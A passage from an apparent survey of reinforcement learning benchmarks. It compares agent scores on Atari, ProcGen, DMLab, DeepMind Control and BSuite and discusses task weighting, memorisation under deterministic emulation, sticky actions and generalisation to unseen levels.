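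BBF does best with eight gradient steps per agent step, but Feigenbaum and colleagues could run only two. This probably explains part of why their score for BBF differs from the 1.045 in Chen and colleagues' table. MeanQ-BBF might also improve with more training, as its designers expect, so its score of 0.96 doesn't show that it is worse than the agents that scored above 1.

Model-based agents are close behind. In *From Observations to Events*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) also trained their agent, EASimulus, five times per game. Its learned model predicts both the next screen and where on the screen something will change. They describe EASimulus as the first model-based agent with an interquartile mean above human level, but their comparison leaves out agents that search ahead before each move, including strong ones such as EfficientZero.

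Scores have risen a lot since the dispute over SimPLe, which was about whether a learned model helps when experience is scarce. In the table by Chen and colleagues, DER has an interquartile mean of 0.183, about a sixth of the best score. The dispute remains open because the best model-free and model-based agents in these papers score about as close to each other as DER and SimPLe did, and small differences between papers may come from differences in protocol.

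DreamerV3 is still a reference point at the large budget of 200 million frames. Hafner and colleagues ran it on all 57 games and reported a median score of 830% of human level, compared with 693% for MuZero. Agents at this budget score far above the reference human player on a typical game, so some researchers now concentrate on games where progress has been slow.

Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, used ten Atari games that require difficult exploration or have long delays between an action and its reward. Their agent, Wayfarer, learns skills such as crossing a room or climbing down a ladder, and can choose a whole skill in one decision. They trained it five times on each game for 200 million frames. It beat Rainbow and IQN, both descendants of DQN, and roughly matched DreamerV3, which had a higher ordinary mean partly because of an exceptional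 score in Beam Rider. No agent scored above zero in Pitfall!

Lintunen and Machado compared Wayfarer with a version that had no skills. They ran this test for only 100 million frames, three times per game, and the skills raised the interquartile mean by 44%. The benefit at 200 million frames could be smaller if the version without skills catches up, or larger if it stalls.

At 400,000 frames, DreamerV3's interquartile mean is less than half of BBF's in the table by Chen and colleagues. At 200 million frames, DreamerV3 is among the leaders, but none of these papers trained BBF for that long, so they don't show which of the two is better at the larger budget. The games differ too. Only three of Wayfarer's ten games, Freeway, Pong and Private Eye, are also in Atari 100k, whose games Feigenbaum and colleagues describe as not requiring advanced exploration or memory. Because the leaders at the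 two budgets have played mostly different games, the budget may not be the main reason that they differ.

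## Task mix: which abilities each suite counts

Most papers sum up a suite by averaging the scores on its tasks, with every task counting equally. The weight of an ability in that average then depends on how many tasks happen to need it:

weight of an ability = tasks that need it ÷ tasks in the suite

An ability's weight in a suite's average depends on how many tasks test it, and designers choose tasks for variety, cost or tradition rather than to set these weights. Laser tag, for example, accounts for 4 of the 30 DMLab tasks, so it makes up 13% of the average, as much as all the language tasks together.

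### The Atari games and the choice of 26

The 57 games of Atari 200M are a mix of sport, shooting, maze and action games. *Atari-5* (Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter, 2022) notes that the games were designed for people, so even those that defeat every agent have a solution that a person can learn. Seven of the 57 (12%) appear on a widely used list of hard exploration games, where an agent may play for a very long time before it finds any reward: Freeway, Gravitar, Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall!, Private Eye, Solaris and Venture.

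In practice they often count for less, because Atari papers usually report the median. The median of 57 scores is the 29th highest, so an agent could score zero on the 28 games below it without changing the median. DreamerV3 can have a median of 830% of human level and still score below the human reference in Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall!, Private Eye and Solaris.

Atari 100k uses 26 of the 57 games. Kaiser and colleagues wanted games that existing model-free agents could solve. According to a footnote, they kept the games in which either SimPLe or Rainbow did better than random play within 100,000 agent steps.

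Atari 100k's selection of 26 games was sensible for a first test, because a game on which every agent scores nothing can't be used to compare them. But it excluded the games that were hardest to learn quickly in 2019, and researchers still use the same list. If a newer agent could make some progress in Montezuma's Revenge after two hours of play, its Atari 100k score wouldn't show it. Only two of the seven hard exploration games, Freeway and Private Eye, are among the 26.

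The rule also weakens the independence that Bellemare and colleagues valued in old console games. Outsiders made the games, but the SimPLe team chose these 26 partly by its own agent's results. This probably gave SimPLe only a small advantage, because a game could also qualify through Rainbow's score.

### ProcGen and DeepMind Control

Four of the 16 ProcGen games are platform games (CoinRun, Ninja, Climber and Jumper). Four more mostly involve shooting or throwing (StarPilot, BossFight, Plunder and Dodgeball), and four take place in mazes or caves (Maze, Heist, Chaser and CaveFlyer). In the other four, the player eats smaller fish (BigFish), steers between walls to collect fruit (FruitBot), crosses a road and a river (Leaper) or digs for diamonds under falling boulders (Miner).

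The 16 games differ mostly in their rules and scenery. Cobbe and colleagues designed them all so that success depends mainly on spotting the important objects on screen and reacting with the right movements. They deliberately kept the need for memory low, and agents with memory did about as well as those without. They also made sure ordinary agents could find the rewards without special exploration methods.

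ProcGen can also test exploration and memory, through optional versions of some games. Eight games have an exploration version, which uses a single difficult level where random play almost never earns a reward. PPO scored zero on all eight after 200 million frames. Seven games have a memory version, with a larger world and, in some cases, a view of only the area around the player. The standard ProcGen average includes none of these versions, so an agent can score very well on it while being poor at both exploration and memory.

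DeepMind Control has more tasks than most papers use. Hafner and colleagues ran 20 of them with images as input and 18 with measurements. They left two tasks with a four-legged robot out of the second set because earlier work had no scores for comparison. Neither set includes the humanoid, one of the suite's most complex bodies.

The 18 tasks use only nine bodies. Four tasks use a pole on a cart, three use a two-legged walker, three use a finger that spins or turns an object, and one uses a running cheetah. In an equal-weight average, the pole and cart therefore account for 22% of the total and the cheetah for less than 6%.

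Many of the tasks are also too easy to tell good agents apart. On 7 of the 18 tasks, all four of the stronger agents in Hafner and colleagues' comparison scored above 900 out of 1,000, so those tasks added nearly the same amount to each agent's average.

### DMLab and BSuite

The names of the 30 DMLab tasks sort them into seven groups:

| Group | Tasks | Share of the average | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
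| Exploration | 8 | 27% | Finding goals or objects in small and large mazes |
| Room puzzles | 5 | 17% | Keys and doors, picking the object that doesn't match |
| Language | 4 | 13% | Answering a question about quantity, selecting a described object |
| Laser tag | 4 | 13% | One or three opponents, on a small or large map |
| Psychology-style tests | 4 | 13% | Visual search, recognising images seen before |
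| Foraging | 3 | 10% | Collecting things on fixed or changing maps |
| Sky mazes | 2 | 7% | Paths that allow no way back |

The suite has fewer distinct designs than tasks. The eight exploration tasks are four designs in two versions each, and the four laser tag tasks are one design with different maps and numbers of opponents. In the laser tag version with one opponent and a large map, no agent in Hafner and colleagues' table scored above zero, even after 10 billion frames. That task counts for a thirtieth of the average score but doesn't distinguish between those agents.

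Tasks in the same group may also need different abilities. After 100 million frames, PPO scored 527 on one "language" task, selecting a described object, which was not far behind DreamerV3's 666. On another, answering questions about quantity, PPO scored 0.3 and DreamerV3 scored 266. The group label doesn't show what made the second task so much harder for PPO.

BSuite is the only one of the six suites whose designers named the abilities first and then built tasks for them. Osband and colleagues list seven categories:

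- basic competence
- credit assignment, which is working out which earlier action led to a later reward
- exploration
- generalisation
- memory
- robustness to noise
- robustness to the scale of rewards

The 23 environments are less evenly spread than this list suggests, because 15 of them are versions of five simple problems: choosing the best of several options, recognising handwritten digits, catching a falling block, balancing a pole and driving a weak car up a hill. Each problem appears once in its basic form, once with random noise in its rewards and once with its rewards multiplied or divided. At 20 configurations each, these 15 environments account for 300 of the 468 configurations. Of the other eight environments, three are about exploration, three about credit assignment and two about memory.

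An average over environments gives variations on five easy problems 65% of the weight and memory 9%. Averaging over the seven categories raises memory to 14%, but one environment can belong to several categories. Osband and colleagues put pole-balancing under basic competence, credit assignment and generalisation, so it enters the average three times, not counting its noisy and rescaled versions.

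The categories are partly a matter of judgement. Osband and colleagues' appendix on BSuite describes two memory experiments but labels both "credit assignment", while Hafner and colleagues count them as memory. BSuite's designers also acknowledge that it has no task aimed at hierarchical learning, in which an agent learns whole skills and chooses among them, as Wayfarer does on Atari.

### Five abilities across the six suites

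The table compares the standard versions of the suites. The entries for sparse reward, where most steps give no reward, are rough because few papers measure it.

| Suite | Sparse reward | Memory | Hard exploration | Continuous control | 3D vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari 200M | Some games | Rarely beyond a few frames | 7 of 57 games | None | Almost none |
| Atari 100k | A few games | Rarely beyond a few frames | 2 of 26 games | None | Almost none |
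| ProcGen | About 6 of 16 games, which pay only at the goal | Little, by design | Little, by design | None | None |
| DMLab | Some tasks, such as finding a goal in a maze | Important in many tasks | 8 of 30 tasks explore mazes | None | All tasks, in first person |
| DeepMind Control | At least 2 of 18 tasks | Little | Little | All tasks | Only an outside view of the body, in the image version |
| BSuite | Mainly the exploration tasks | 2 of 23 environments | 3 of 23 environments | None | None |

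No task combines first-person vision with continuous control, although a robot with a camera on its head needs both. Only DMLab includes language.

The same word, such as "exploration", can also mean different things in different rows. In DMLab's exploration tasks, the agent searches a maze. In BSuite's Deep Sea, the agent receives a small penalty for every step towards the only large reward, and it reaches that reward only if it makes the right choice at every step. An agent that moves at random on a 50-row grid has a 1 in 2⁵⁰ chance of reaching the reward in each episode. Being good at searching mazes may not help with Deep Sea.

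### Equal weights, unequal influence

Even when tasks have equal weight, a task has more influence on the result if its scores can grow very large or if agents differ widely on it.

DreamerV3's mean score on Atari 100k is 125% of human level, but its median is only 49%. Two of the 26 games, Boxing and Krull, contribute 40% of the summed scores behind that mean, and adding Up N Down and Crazy Climber brings the share to 62%. In Boxing, the human reference player scored only 12 points, so DreamerV3's 82 points convert to 683% of human level. That adds more to the mean than the 16 lowest-scoring games combined.

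ProcGen avoids the problem of runaway scores by giving each game a minimum and a maximum:

normalised score = (score − minimum) ÷ (maximum − minimum)

The minimum is what an agent can earn without seeing the screen, and the maximum is the best score that is possible or practical. Nearly all results fall between 0 and 1. Cobbe and colleagues also tried to make the games similarly difficult, so that a few of them wouldn't dominate the average.

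Leaving out a single game can change which agent leads a close comparison. Over 50 million frames, DreamerV3 averaged 66.0% on ProcGen, and PPG, a specialised relative of PPO, averaged 64.9%. PPG scored 31.3 in BigFish against DreamerV3's 8.6, while DreamerV3 scored 8.5 in Heist against PPG's 3.8. If Cobbe and colleagues had left Heist out of the suite, PPG would lead by 67.8% to 65.0%, and if they had left out BigFish, DreamerV3 would lead by 69.0% to 64.0%. Hafner and colleagues trained DreamerV3 only once per game here, so a one-point lead would mean little even with the full suite.

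A single task also determines which agent leads on DeepMind Control. With measurements as input, DreamerV3 averaged 754 over the 18 tasks and D4PG, a model-free agent for continuous control, averaged 733. (The preprint swaps the labels for the means and medians.) DreamerV3's whole lead comes from Finger Turn Hard, where it scored 889 and D4PG scored 421. Without that task, D4PG would lead slightly, 752 to 746.

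### How few games predict the Atari result

If many games measure much the same thing, a few of them should be enough to predict the overall score. Aitchison and colleagues tested this because running the full suite is expensive. They estimated that one run of Rainbow on all 57 games would cost about $10,700 to $35,800 in rented computing.

They collected published scores for 62 algorithms, each with results on at least 40 of the games. Human-normalised scores differ by orders of magnitude between games, so they first compressed each one:

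compressed score = log₁₀(1 + score), with negative scores set to zero

Then they tried every set of five games. For each set, they fitted a weighted sum of the five compressed scores to the compressed median over all the games, and checked the prediction on held-out algorithms. The best set, Atari-5, consists of Battle Zone, Double Dunk, Name This Game, Phoenix and Q\*bert.

In the results below, R² is the share of the variation in the median that the chosen games explain.

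| Games used | Typical error in the median | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Name This Game alone | 27.4% | 0.864 |
| Best three of the Atari-5 games | 13.7% | 0.976 |
| All five Atari-5 games | 10.4% | 0.984 |
| Atari-10, which adds five more games | 7.2% | 0.992 |
| The seven games of the first DQN paper | 38.9% | 0.756 |

One well-chosen game predicts the median score better than the seven games in the original DQN work. Those seven include Pong, which is of little use for comparing algorithms because most of them easily reach its low maximum score.

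Aitchison and colleagues also predicted scores on individual games. Atari-5 explained 71.5% of the variation in compressed scores across the suite, and Atari-10 explained 80%. The most closely related games were Alien and Ms. Pac-Man. They have very similar rules and differ mainly in their graphics, so an equal-weight average effectively counts the same game twice.

The main exceptions were the hard exploration games, whose scores Atari-5 predicted poorly. Skiing scores, unusually, tended to be lower for algorithms that did well on Alien, Frostbite, Ms. Pac-Man and River Raid. Skiing gives the whole score at the end of the run, and agents easily learn to race downhill and ignore the penalties for missing flags.

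These correlations don't prove that the 57 games need only five or ten abilities. The 62 algorithms range from simple networks to MuZero and had very different amounts of training. An algorithm with far more training will do better on almost every game, so scores correlate across games even if the games need different abilities. Among algorithms of similar strength, the differences between games may matter more.

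Aitchison and colleagues tested Atari-5 on four related algorithms from a newer paper whose results weren't in their data. Its estimated medians were 12.6% to 26.0% too low, but the errors were similar for all four algorithms, so the order was nearly right. Only IQN and C51 changed places. Their true medians were 129 and 109, and Atari-5 estimated them at 95 and 96.

If two algorithms differ only on a game outside the Atari-5 subset, no score computed from the subset can show the difference. Aitchison and colleagues therefore recommend comparing Atari-5 scores only with other Atari-5 scores, and testing the hard exploration games separately when exploration matters.

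### Whether "Hopper" names one ability

All these counts rely on sorting tasks by their names or descriptions. Voelcker and colleagues' comparison of two Hopper tasks tests whether that sorting is reliable, because the tasks share a name, a physics simulator and nearly the same aim of hopping forward without falling.

| | OpenAI Gym | DeepMind Control |
|---|---|---|
| Body | Torso, thigh, leg and foot, with three powered joints | An extra link in the torso, with a fourth powered joint |
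| Reward | A bonus for staying upright, plus a bonus for forward speed, minus a small cost for using force | Between 0 and 1 at each step |
| End of an episode | When the robot falls over | After 1,000 steps, even if the robot has fallen |

The third difference makes the second worse because a robot that falls early in the DeepMind version earns nothing for the rest of the episode. An untrained agent therefore receives very little reward.

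Voelcker and colleagues chose four algorithms, all originally published with results on the Gym version. SAC, a model-free method, earned some reward on both robots. MBPO and ALM add a learned model to model-free methods. Both did at least as well as SAC on Gym but earned nothing on the DeepMind version. DIAYN is designed to learn a set of easily distinguished skills without using the reward, so the researchers judged it by looking at the movements it produced.

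Judging by the other three, a researcher who used only Gym would conclude that a learned model helps a robot hop, while one who used only DeepMind Control would conclude the opposite. When Gym episodes continued after a fall, SAC and ALM still did well but MBPO struggled, so the rule for ending episodes may explain some of MBPO's failure but not ALM's.

Whether a fall ends the episode mattered a great deal for DIAYN. In the original Gym experiments, DIAYN produced a variety of hops and other movements. In the DeepMind version, the robot dropped into one pose after another and stayed still, since lying in 20 different positions is an easy way to make its behaviors distinguishable. That strategy doesn't work when a fall ends the episode, so DIAYN's apparent ability to learn movements came partly from the task.

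The two robots have different bodies and controls, which might make the result unsurprising, but Voelcker and colleagues argue that such details shouldn't matter this much if both tasks stand for the same problem. Their choice of settings could also explain the result. They kept the settings from the original papers, which researchers had chosen for Gym. Some moderate tuning didn't rescue MBPO or ALM, but a wider search might have.

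A larger study suggests that the pattern isn't limited to Hopper. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024), in *Stealing That Free Lunch*, ran MBPO on 6 Gym tasks and 15 DeepMind Control tasks, six times each. MBPO without its model-generated experience is SAC, so comparing the two isolates the effect of that experience. The generated experience helped or did no harm on the Gym tasks. On 6 of the 15 DeepMind tasks, MBPO never improved on a random policy, while SAC learned. ALM failed in the same way on those six tasks, and it too learned well without the generated experience.

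Inaccurate models were part of the problem. Their prediction error settled well below 25% of the size of the predicted quantity in Gym, but was above 100% in the DeepMind hopper tasks. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil replaced the learned model with the simulator itself, which makes no errors. MBPO then made progress on tasks where it had failed completely, but it still didn't reliably learn faster than SAC on four of the six tasks tested. Changing the model's size and how often it trained didn't help, and the rest of the gap has no agreed explanation.

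Not every agent that learns a model fails this way. Voelcker and colleagues note that TD-MPC2 performs strongly on the DeepMind Hopper, even though episodes continue after a fall. DreamerV3, which also trains on predicted experience, scored highest of five agents on the same task when Hafner and colleagues compared them using measurements as input, though its score was only 113 out of 1,000. Its designers didn't test it on Gym, so we don't know whether it would keep its advantage there.

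## Random dynamics and memorised action sequences

Simulated tasks also differ in how random they are. On the original Atari emulator, which has no randomness, an agent can get a high score by replaying a memorised sequence of joystick inputs without using the screen.

### Why memorising works on Atari

The Atari 2600 console had no source of random numbers. Resetting a game could still leave its timers and memory in one of several states, but the Arcade Learning Environment contains code that prevents this, as Machado and colleagues explain. Every episode therefore starts in the same state, and in almost every game the same inputs then produce the same screens, rewards and ending.

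Suppose an agent presses buttons at random in Space Invaders and scores 500. If it stores those inputs and repeats them in the next episode, it will score 500 again. It can then change the end of the sequence, keep the change if the score goes up, and repeat the process, all without learning what an alien looks like.

An open-loop policy follows a fixed list of actions, while a closed-loop policy chooses each action in response to what the agent observes. Open-loop policies are of little use on most real problems, because a robot, for example, can rarely repeat a situation exactly. In a deterministic game, however, both kinds can earn the same score.

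### The Brute

Machado and colleagues measured how well memorising works with the Brute, an algorithm that some of them had designed to exploit determinism. It keeps a record of histories. A history is everything that has happened since the start of the episode:

history = first action, first screen and reward, second action, second screen and reward, …

The Brute stores these histories as a tree. The root is the start of the game, and each action leads to a new node. Each node represents one complete history, so two identical screens reached by different routes are separate nodes, and nothing the Brute learns at one carries over to the other.

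At each node, the Brute estimates the value of every action it has tried:

value of an action = reward that follows + highest value among the actions tried next

After an episode, it updates these values from the last step back to the first. Say the first episode earns 10 points. In the second, the agent repeats the opening, does something different halfway through and earns 30. The values along the shared opening rise from 10 to 30, so the agent takes the new route next time. If a third attempt earns only 5, the values don't fall, because the 30-point route is still available. In a deterministic game, trying an action once is enough to know what it leads to.

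The Brute usually follows the best route it has found, but occasionally takes a random action to look for a better one. It takes fewer random actions at nodes it has visited often, so it varies the opening less over time. Once it leaves the known tree, it has no values to compare and acts at random until the episode ends.

The Brute's search is very crude. Machado and colleagues limited episodes to five minutes and used an action repeat of 5, so an episode could contain 3,600 decisions with 18 possible actions each. Their budget of 50 million frames allowed only about 2,800 episodes of that length. They think the method works because individual actions matter little in most Atari games, as long as the agent pursues the right general aim. Bellemare and colleagues reported in 2015, under a different protocol, that the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

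### Sticky actions and the delays they cause

Machado and colleagues proposed sticky actions to make memorising fail. On every frame, the emulator either accepts the agent's action or repeats the one it executed on the previous frame:

- with probability 1 − p, it executes the agent's chosen action
- with probability p, it executes the previous action again

The usual value of p is 0.25. The rule has no effect while the agent keeps choosing the same action, but when the agent switches, the new action may start late.

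For a delay of exactly k frames, the emulator has to repeat the old action k times and then accept the new one. The probability is therefore:

P(delay of k frames) = pᵏ × (1 − p) = 0.25ᵏ × 0.75

| Delay | Probability |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| 1 frame | 18.75% |
| 2 frames | 4.7% |
| 3 frames | 1.2% |
| 4 frames or more | 0.4% |

Machado and colleagues print this formula with p and 1 − p swapped, as (1 − p)ᵏ × p. This must be a mistake, because they write elsewhere that a new action has a 25% chance of *not* starting at once. The printed formula would give it only a 25% chance of starting at once and an average delay of three frames.

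The average delay is the sum of the chances that the delay lasts at least one frame, at least two frames, and so on:

average delay = p + p² + p³ + … = p ÷ (1 − p) = 0.25 ÷ 0.75 = ⅓ of a frame

With a 0.25 chance on each frame that the previous action repeats, a new action is delayed by a third of a frame on average, or less than 6 milliseconds at 60 frames a second. Agents usually hold each action for four frames, and the previous action stays in effect for all four only 0.4% of the time (0.25⁴, or 1 in 256).

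Such small delays are enough to disrupt a long list of inputs. A list that changes action ten times has a 5.6% chance (0.75¹⁰) of running with no delay. With 50 changes, the chance is less than one in a million. A one-frame delay is often harmless in the game itself, but if it changes even one screen, the Brute is in a history it has not encountered before.

Sticky actions also let the agent change its action during a delay. In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid and loses a life by jumping off the edge. An agent about to land on the edge can release the joystick in advance, and the emulator will very probably stop repeating the old move in time. A rule that delayed every input by a random number of frames would keep repeating the old move until the delay ran out, so the character would fall off more often.

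### Five games with and without sticky actions

Machado and colleagues trained the Brute and DQN on five games for 50 million frames, with and without sticky actions. The scores below are averages over the last 100 episodes of training, and then over 24 runs for the Brute and 5 for DQN. The random-play scores come from Hafner and colleagues' reference values.

| Game | Random play | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
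|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 210 | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 364 | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 0 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 68 | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 148 | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Without sticky actions, the Brute scored about twice as much as DQN on Asterix and Space Invaders. With them, its Asterix score fell by 96%, and it did little better than random play on any of the five games. DQN's scores hardly changed. Its Asterix score fell from 3,501 to 3,123, but this may be chance, since its runs without sticky actions varied by about 400 points on that game.

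The experiment shows that sticky actions stop one very effective form of memorising, so a high score with sticky actions is unlikely to come from a Brute-like search. It gives weaker evidence that DQN is robust, because both agents trained with sticky actions in the sticky condition, so DQN had 50 million frames to adapt to the delays. Machado and colleagues didn't train DQN in the deterministic game and then switch sticky actions on, which would have tested more directly whether its policy depended on exact timing.

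In 2015, Hausknecht and Stone tested how randomness affected agents' performance in 61 games, and Machado and colleagues reproduce the results. The agents were neural networks produced by an evolutionary algorithm. Those that had memorised action sequences did much worse when the researchers added mild randomness, including a rule equivalent to sticky actions. Networks trained with some randomness scored lower in the deterministic games but coped better with the added randomness.

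Even in the deterministic condition, DQN took a random action in 1% of its decisions, or about once every eight seconds of play, so it regularly had to continue from situations that its learned policy alone would not have produced. This may partly explain why sticky actions affected it so little.

Machado and colleagues wanted sticky actions to leave the difficulty unchanged for agents that don't rely on determinism, but their results for a third agent raise some doubt about this. Sarsa(λ) with Blob-PROST learns from hand-designed descriptions of the coloured shapes on screen rather than with a neural network. Its score fell on all five games, by 10% to 19% on every game except Freeway. Either it had been benefiting a little from determinism, or the delays make some games slightly harder for any agent. Machado and colleagues also compared both learning agents with older published results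 on a much larger set of games. They found lower scores only in Breakout, Gopher and Pong, but the older results also came from different protocols.

Cobbe and colleagues raise the more basic objection that sticky actions treat the problem only superficially, because the agent still meets nearly identical situations over and over. A delayed jump changes when the player lands but not where the platforms are. An agent could learn to correct small timing errors and still memorise the game's layout.

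### Other ways to add randomness

Researchers had tried several other remedies before sticky actions, and Machado and colleagues object to each of them:

| Method | What is random | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Initial no-ops | The agent does nothing for a random number of frames at the start | The rest of the episode is deterministic, and in Freeway the wait has no effect |
| Human starts | The episode begins at a point taken from a person's game | The rest is deterministic, and scores from different starting points aren't comparable |
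| Random action noise | The emulator sometimes replaces the agent's action with a random one | One wrong move can be fatal, as on the edge of the pyramid in Q\*bert |
| Random frame skips | Each action lasts for a random number of frames | New actions always start at once, and the agent can't react until the current one ends |

The first two methods change only the start of the episode. If an agent waits between 0 and 30 frames, there are at most 31 starting states, and a memorising agent can learn a separate action sequence for each. Machado and colleagues note that methods like the Brute still perform well under both. An agent can also still exploit a bug with perfectly timed inputs, which they report is possible in Q\*bert.

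Human starts test an agent in a wider range of situations, but somebody has to choose them. A full game of Pong is worth up to 21 points, but an agent that starts late can't reach that score however well it plays.

Random action noise resembles the occasional random actions many agents take to explore. It can do more damage than sticky actions because a random move may be one that no sensible player would make at that moment, while a sticky action only repeats an action the agent recently chose.

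Random frame skips are the most similar to sticky actions, since they also affect the timing of actions but not which action is chosen. However, they require every agent to use frame skipping, and they make discounting partly random because it depends on how many frames each action lasts.

The version number of a game can determine which of these methods is used. *Atari*, a documentation page for the widely used Gymnasium library, lists three versions of each game. Version 5 has sticky actions with a probability of 0.25 and holds each action for five frames. Version 4 has no sticky actions but holds each action for two, three or four frames at random. Version 0 has both sticky actions and random hold lengths. Two reported scores on Amidar may therefore come from agents trained with different kinds of randomness.

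### Randomness in the other suites

Instead of using sticky actions, ProcGen randomises the levels, and its games are deterministic once a level has started. Even in Chaser, where the enemies seem to move unpredictably, the level's seed fixes their choices. An agent could in principle memorise a winning sequence of actions for one level, but that sequence would be useless on the next.

DeepMind Control has no joystick delays or generated levels of this kind. Episodes vary mainly in the body's starting position, and this variation differs from task to task. Whether a fixed sequence of movements could succeed therefore depends on the task's starting states. For example, a sequence that balances a pole from one starting angle may fail from another.

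In DMLab, the amount of variation also depends on the task. For example, one of its three foraging tasks has a fixed map, and the other two have varying maps. An agent could still memorise where things are on the fixed map.

BSuite deliberately includes some deterministic tasks. In the basic version of Deep Sea, the same sequence of moves always solves a given grid. Memorising the sequence is acceptable because the experiment tests whether the agent can find it. The suite also has a stochastic version of Deep Sea and tasks with noisy rewards. Hafner and colleagues list scores of 1.00 on the basic version and 0.90 on the stochastic one for Bootstrapped DQN, an agent designed for exploration, and zero on both for DreamerV3.

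### Atari 200M and Atari 100k

Sticky actions are now the usual setting for Atari 200M. Hafner and colleagues used them for DreamerV3 on all 57 games. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, the DreamerV2 paper, reports results with sticky actions on 55 games.

Practice on Atari 100k is less settled. In *Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cetin, Chamberlain and colleagues (2022) ran its 26 games with sticky actions. Hafner and colleagues write only that they used the environments "as originally introduced". They also list differences between six agents' protocols, including whether each agent uses information about lost lives, but don't cover sticky actions. "Atari 100k" can therefore refer to either a random or a deterministic environment.

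Memorisation is probably less of a danger at the smaller budget. An Atari 100k run allows only about 22 five-minute episodes, so a search like the Brute's has few chances to find a good action sequence. But the setting could still affect scores by making the games slightly harder.

This matters most when comparing scores from different papers. Cetin and colleagues had Rainbow represent what it sees in a curved geometry suited to tree-like data, and its mean human-normalised score rose from 0.353 to 0.686. Both versions played with sticky actions, so the comparison is fair. If another paper reports 0.75 without sticky actions, part of the difference may come from the environment. The results of Machado and colleagues suggest that sticky actions could change a learning agent's score by anything from nothing to about a fifth, but they measured this after 125 times as many frames as Atari 100k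 allows.

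## Unseen levels and the generalisation gap

Sticky actions change the timing of an agent's moves, but the agent still plays the same levels. Generalising to new levels means playing levels of a familiar game that the agent never saw in training, which is a separate ability from coping with random dynamics. An agent that has memorised one maze may recover well when a move starts late and still get lost in another maze. Conversely, a ProcGen agent may find its way through a new maze without ever having experienced delayed moves, since ProcGen doesn't include them.

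The usual measure is the generalisation gap:

generalisation gap = average score on training levels − average score on unseen levels

A gap near zero means that the agent plays new levels about as well as familiar ones, but it may play both badly.

### How ProcGen builds a level

*DiscoGen* (2026) defines procedural generation as creating levels with a program that follows rules, rather than designing each one by hand. Every ProcGen level has a seed, a number that fixes all of the program's random choices. The same seed always gives the same level, so researchers can train an agent on levels 0 to 199 and keep the rest for testing.

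The program picks the background and the images for the objects in every game. What else varies depends on the game:

- In Maze, it builds mazes from 3 × 3 to 25 × 25 cells. It starts with every cell walled in, then removes walls at random between areas that aren't yet connected.
- In StarPilot, it chooses which enemies and obstacles appear, and when.
- In Leaper, it sets the number of road and river lanes and the timing of the cars and logs.
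- In BossFight, it sets the boss's health, the number of rounds and the order of the attacks.

Cobbe and colleagues believe that more than 99% of the levels in each game are solvable. The suite's easy and hard settings describe the whole collection of levels, and individual levels vary a lot in difficulty under both.

Unseen levels test generalisation only to the features that the level generator varies. In CoinRun, the player always starts on the far left and the coin is always on the far right. An agent trained without seeing the screen still earns 5 of the 10 possible points.

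### Unlimited levels or a few hundred

Cobbe and colleagues proposed two ways to use the suite. To measure sample efficiency, they train and test on the full range of levels. To measure generalisation, they train on a fixed set of levels, 500 on hard difficulty or 200 on easy, and test on the full range, which is so large that nearly every test level is new. Training takes about 3 GPU hours per game on easy and 24 on hard.

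When training levels are unlimited, an agent gets a new level in almost every episode. If episodes last 500 frames on average, a run of 50 million frames covers 100,000 levels. Memorising levels is little use, so the agent has to learn skills that apply across levels. But the training levels are as new to it as the test levels, so there is no generalisation gap to measure. The score measures how well the agent learns from varied levels.

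Hafner and colleagues trained DreamerV3 in this way, on the hard setting, so their ProcGen result doesn't show how it would do on new levels after training on only 200. If another team trains its agent on 200 levels and tests it on the rest, the result does show this for that agent, but both teams will report a score on "ProcGen".

Other papers use the name for further variations. In *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026), agents train on 200 fixed levels, half easy and half hard, and are scored on the same levels. That may be enough for a study of how training works, but it doesn't test agents on unseen levels. In *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025), the learned model trains on a million recorded steps per game from 200 levels, and testing uses other levels. Even the standard split varies between papers. In *Impoola* (2025), Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues call 100 million frames the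 recommended training length for the hard setting and use 1,000 levels, whereas Cobbe and colleagues used 200 million frames and 500 levels.

| Experiment | Difficulty | Training levels | Test levels | Frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cobbe and colleagues, sample efficiency | Hard | Unlimited | Full range | 200 million |
| Cobbe and colleagues, generalisation | Hard | 500 | Full range | 200 million |
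| Cobbe and colleagues, generalisation | Easy | 200 | Full range | 25 million |
| Hafner and colleagues | Hard | Unlimited | Full range | 50 million |
| Trumpp and colleagues, generalisation | Hard | 1,000 | Full range | 100 million |
| *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* | Half easy, half hard | 200 | The same 200 | 25 million |

Chen and colleagues follow the easy split but test only on levels from 200 onwards, so no training levels appear in the test set.

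### How many levels an agent needs

In the original experiments, Cobbe and colleagues trained PPO on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, for 200 million frames on each set. With small sets, agents in almost every game did far better on the training levels than on new ones. Closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels. They recommend 500 levels for routine use because agents start to generalise at around that number, and the full experiment takes too much compute to repeat regularly.

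In many games, scores on the training levels also rose once the set was large enough. This is surprising, since a larger set is harder to memorise, and training scores in other kinds of machine learning commonly fall as the set grows. Cobbe and colleagues think the range of levels acts as a curriculum. An agent can presumably learn from the easier levels what it needs for the harder ones.

Most of these results were published as charts, but Cetin and colleagues give exact figures for PPO trained on 200 levels. The table shows some of their scores converted to ProcGen's normalised scale, where 0 is the score for playing without seeing the screen.

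| Game | Training levels | Unseen levels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heist | 0.60 | −0.09 | 0.69 |
| Maze | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| FruitBot | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| BigFish | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Average of all 16 games | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.21 |

BigFish has the smallest gap of these four games only because PPO barely learned to play it. FruitBot's gap is nearly twice as large, but PPO played its unseen levels well.

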